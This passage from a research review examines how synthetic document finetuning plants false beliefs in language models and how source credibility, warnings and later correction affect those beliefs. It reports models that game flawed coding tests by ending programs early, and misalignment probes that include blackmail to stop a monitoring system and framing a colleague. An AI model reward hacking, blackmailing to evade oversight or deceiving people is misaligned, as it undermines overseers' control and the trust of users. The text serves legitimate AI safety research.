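An older result also suggests that repetition matters. Slocum and colleagues cite Kang and Choi (2023) for the idea that models resolve conflicts in their training text by how often each claim appears. Frequency is a reasonable guide to truth only when writers check claims for themselves instead of copying one another.

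Models can sometimes discount repetition when they read several documents in a prompt. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) describes experiments in which the prompt began with documents on both sides of a question, and researchers then added more on one side. With Llama 3.1 70B, extra paraphrases lost their effect faster than distinct documents did. But in some tests of smaller models, paraphrases had the stronger effect. Ordinary training never requires a model to compare a document with the ones it saw earlier, so even a model that can notice repetition in a prompt has no obvious chance to do so in training.

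### Who seems to be speaking

Slocum and colleagues also rewrote their finished documents to make them look more or less credible. One version cited well-known people and institutions, another cited believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations. These changes did not affect how well the model learned the false facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so lower credibility may not be what weakened belief.

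Earlier work had suggested that the source would matter. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random aliases and finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on questions and answers about them. A question might ask what "xyz" did, with the answer "Queen". Separate definitions matched each alias to a person, and each began with one of two random strings marking its source. Definitions from one source always fitted the answers, while those from the other never did. For example, an unreliable definition might identify "abc" as Socrates when every answer about "abc" fitted someone else.

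They then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, all correct and without accompanying questions. Nothing in this second stage rewarded the model for treating the sources differently. It still answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had come from the source with the good record. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it was larger when the labels had been a more reliable guide in the first stage.

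This is fairly good evidence that ordinary training can take account of a source's record, though one result doesn't fit. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with definitions from a third source it had never seen than with those from the reliable one, and they could not explain why. A source was also "reliable" in this experiment only because its definitions helped the model predict other text. A model would learn to trust Wikipedia over an anonymous forum in this way only if Wikipedia had been more useful for predicting the rest of its training text.

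That may be why famous names made no difference to SDF. Llama may not have learned in pretraining that documents naming real institutions predict other text much better than documents naming invented ones. The 40,000 documents may also have been enough to install the facts whatever the source, which would hide a small effect. A test with 5,000 documents, which leave many facts only partly installed, would be more sensitive.

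A claim's source has a clearer effect when a model reads conflicting claims in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that 13 open models preferred information from institutions such as governments and newspapers, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

### Documents that say they are false

The hardest test of whether a model weighs the evidence in its training documents is to tell it that they are false. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document, saying that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. In a third, they labeled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan".

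These warnings reduced belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were false. Evidently, the models either did not apply that ability during training or learned the claims despite it.

Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, and it learned from them anyway. After training, models rated the documents about their own false fact as more realistic, and for the Kansas vote and the drug Relyvrio, as more realistic than ordinary web text. These models had learned the false fact from the documents they were judging, so their increased trust was less reasonable than trusting a source because it agrees with what you already believed.

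Labelling the story as false did work when the researchers trained a model on invented chats with a system prompt that set out the story, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the instruction made the model adopt a role, and that training then changed the role rather than the model's ordinary beliefs.

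A simpler explanation may be that when the prompt contains the false story, the model can predict the next words without changing its weights much. In the simple picture of training, raising p from 0.01 to 0.95 makes each step about a twentieth as large. Sutradhar and Roger's tagged prompts relied on something similar. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the false story and had much less effect. The instruction to pretend seems to matter too.

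Models also find it hard to ignore a bad source in a prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports tests in which a Gemma model and a Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions after reading another predictor's answer and how often that predictor was right. If a predictor is right with probability r on a question with four options, and its errors are spread evenly, its answer should change the odds of that option against any other by a factor of

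3r / (1 − r)

At r = 0.25 the factor is 1, so the predictor's answer should make no difference, and at r = 0 it should rule that option out. Both models moved towards the answer in both cases. They also moved further towards it at a stated reliability of 1% than at 5%.

This evidence suggests that a model learns from SDF documents mainly by predicting their text, and only slightly by weighing them as evidence. It still learns more than their wording. After training only on English documents, Slocum and colleagues' models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. But how much the models accepted a claim depended more on the claim itself than on who had made it.

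### Correcting the claim afterwards

A source can also lose its credibility after a model has learned from it, as when a newspaper retracts an article. We found no experiment that tests whether a model gives up an installed fact after the fact's source is discredited. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied a cruder remedy, training the model again on the truth.

Researchers trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matched control models on the same statements with the right capitals. To test whether the models used these facts, the researchers built a guessing game with eight city cards. A fixed program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities, then picks the card that best fits the answers. In direct tests, eight models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of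 the time on average. But in the game, their answers led the program to the false capital only 2.7 to 21.3% of the time.

The researchers then trained one of the misled models on the true capitals. It again favoured them in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its answers led the program to the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than random guessing. A control model with the same extra training scored 88.4%. Only 25 of the misled model's 825 games ended with the false capital, so it was probably no longer relying on the falsehood. It answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was correct. The training seems to have damaged its ability to use what it had learned about capitals.

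The corrected model scored much higher, at 82.7%, when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. The severe failure also comes from only three runs of a single model. Some other models lost the ability to play the game after the same correction, even if they had never seen false statements.

Tian and Rizoiu also used false documents written by people. Facebook posts during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts said in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions.

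Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure 183. In another test, passages with the correct figure of 24 but the phrase "arrests for arson" led models to report arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages with the figure 183 but accurate wording about charges never led models to report arrests. Someone who believed in a wave of arson because of the number of arrests should become less sure on learning that the number was wrong. The models had learned the story and the figure separately, so correcting the figure might not change the story.

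### What the model learns next

A belief can also affect what someone learns from later experience. A new employee who thinks her firm allows long lunches learns nothing bad about herself from taking one. If she thinks the firm forbids them, she may start to see herself as someone who breaks rules.

Something similar can happen when a model learns reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked. Models that learn this through reinforcement learning can become broadly misaligned and, for example, deceive people or help them do harm. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during that training that reward hacking is acceptable, can prevent the broader misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether SDF could give a model the same protection in advance.

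They generated about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The documents totalled 200 million tokens, ten times what Slocum and colleagues used for a fact. After training on them, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct expressed significantly more approval of reward hacking than before on tests adapted from the belief depth work, including under hostile prompts and in debate. It also judged its own reward hacking more favourably.

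Jose and Stastny then gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They scored misalignment on ten measures, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking trading rules. The five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four runs with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55. If the documents made no difference, the chance that the four runs with them would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126.

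The documents had therefore made the problem worse, even though the model now said reward hacking was acceptable. Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning, mostly on the blackmail test, but a clear gap remained without that test. Inoculation prompting kept the scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

To find out whether SDF could affect later learning at all, they wrote about 19,000 more documents saying that reward hackers favour consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge an act by its results. These documents and learning to cheat each had little effect alone, but together they made the model give substantially more consequentialist answers.

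Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, SDF can add a new association but has difficulty overriding an old one. The original model had no strong link between reward hacking and consequentialism, but pretraining had presumably linked reward hacking to bad behaviour. They suggest that the documents may have strengthened that old link while also teaching the model to describe reward hacking favourably.

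The distinction is less clear than it sounds. The researchers acknowledge that the first set of documents also added a new association, between reward hacking and being helpful. They used only one model and one set of coding problems. A more carefully designed set of documents might have worked. The documents taught that something is acceptable, and such beliefs may behave differently from beliefs about ovens.

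If the distinction applies to ordinary facts, 450°F is a hard case, because the model has already learned from recipes to associate cakes with 350°F. A model might pass every test of belief depth and still learn something unexpected from further training on cooking tasks. But the experiment doesn't show that a trained belief would do better, because nobody has tested a model that learned from ordinary pretraining that reward hacking is acceptable.

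The success of inoculation prompting also complicates the idea of belief depth. In Slocum and colleagues' debates, models abandoned prompted claims far more readily than SDF claims, yet here a prompt prevented the harmful learning and SDF did not. While the prompt is present, a claim that a model readily abandons in debate may still influence its training more than an SDF claim does.

### A fair comparison

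Researchers could isolate the effect of evidence by installing the same fact in three copies of a model. The winner of an election held after the model's training text ends would work well, because real articles about it exist and the model has no old answer to overcome. One copy would train on those articles, another would train on invented articles making the same claims, and the third would be edited directly.

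The copies would need to hold the fact equally strongly at the start. The researchers could adjust the number of articles and the size of the edit until each copy gave the right winner a credence of 0.9 across a wide range of questions. A single question would not be enough, because a direct edit can work very well on one wording and badly on others. The edited copy would also need some unrelated training, since Tian and Rizoiu found that even training on true statements can spoil a model's decisions.

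Each copy would then read the same counter-evidence. An official record naming a different winner should lower the credence of all three. A notice that the newspapers had withdrawn their reports would be more informative. If a copy started with a credence of 0.5 and reached 0.9 only because of the articles, the withdrawal should return it to about 0.5. The directly edited copy never received the articles, so it would serve as a control. If its credence fell just as far, the models would probably be reacting to the notice itself rather than to the loss of the evidence behind their belief.

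The copy trained on real articles and the copy trained on invented ones might well behave alike, because the text need not contain any sign of which articles reporters wrote. Someone who thinks a belief's origin matters could accept that result and still hold that the first copy has better grounds for its answer, since having better grounds doesn't imply responding differently.

No study found so far makes this comparison. Slocum and colleagues gave the same challenges to models edited by prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF, but they did not match the strength of the beliefs first, and they had no group trained on real documents. Tian and Rizoiu matched true and false training closely and applied the same correction after both, but did not test direct edits.
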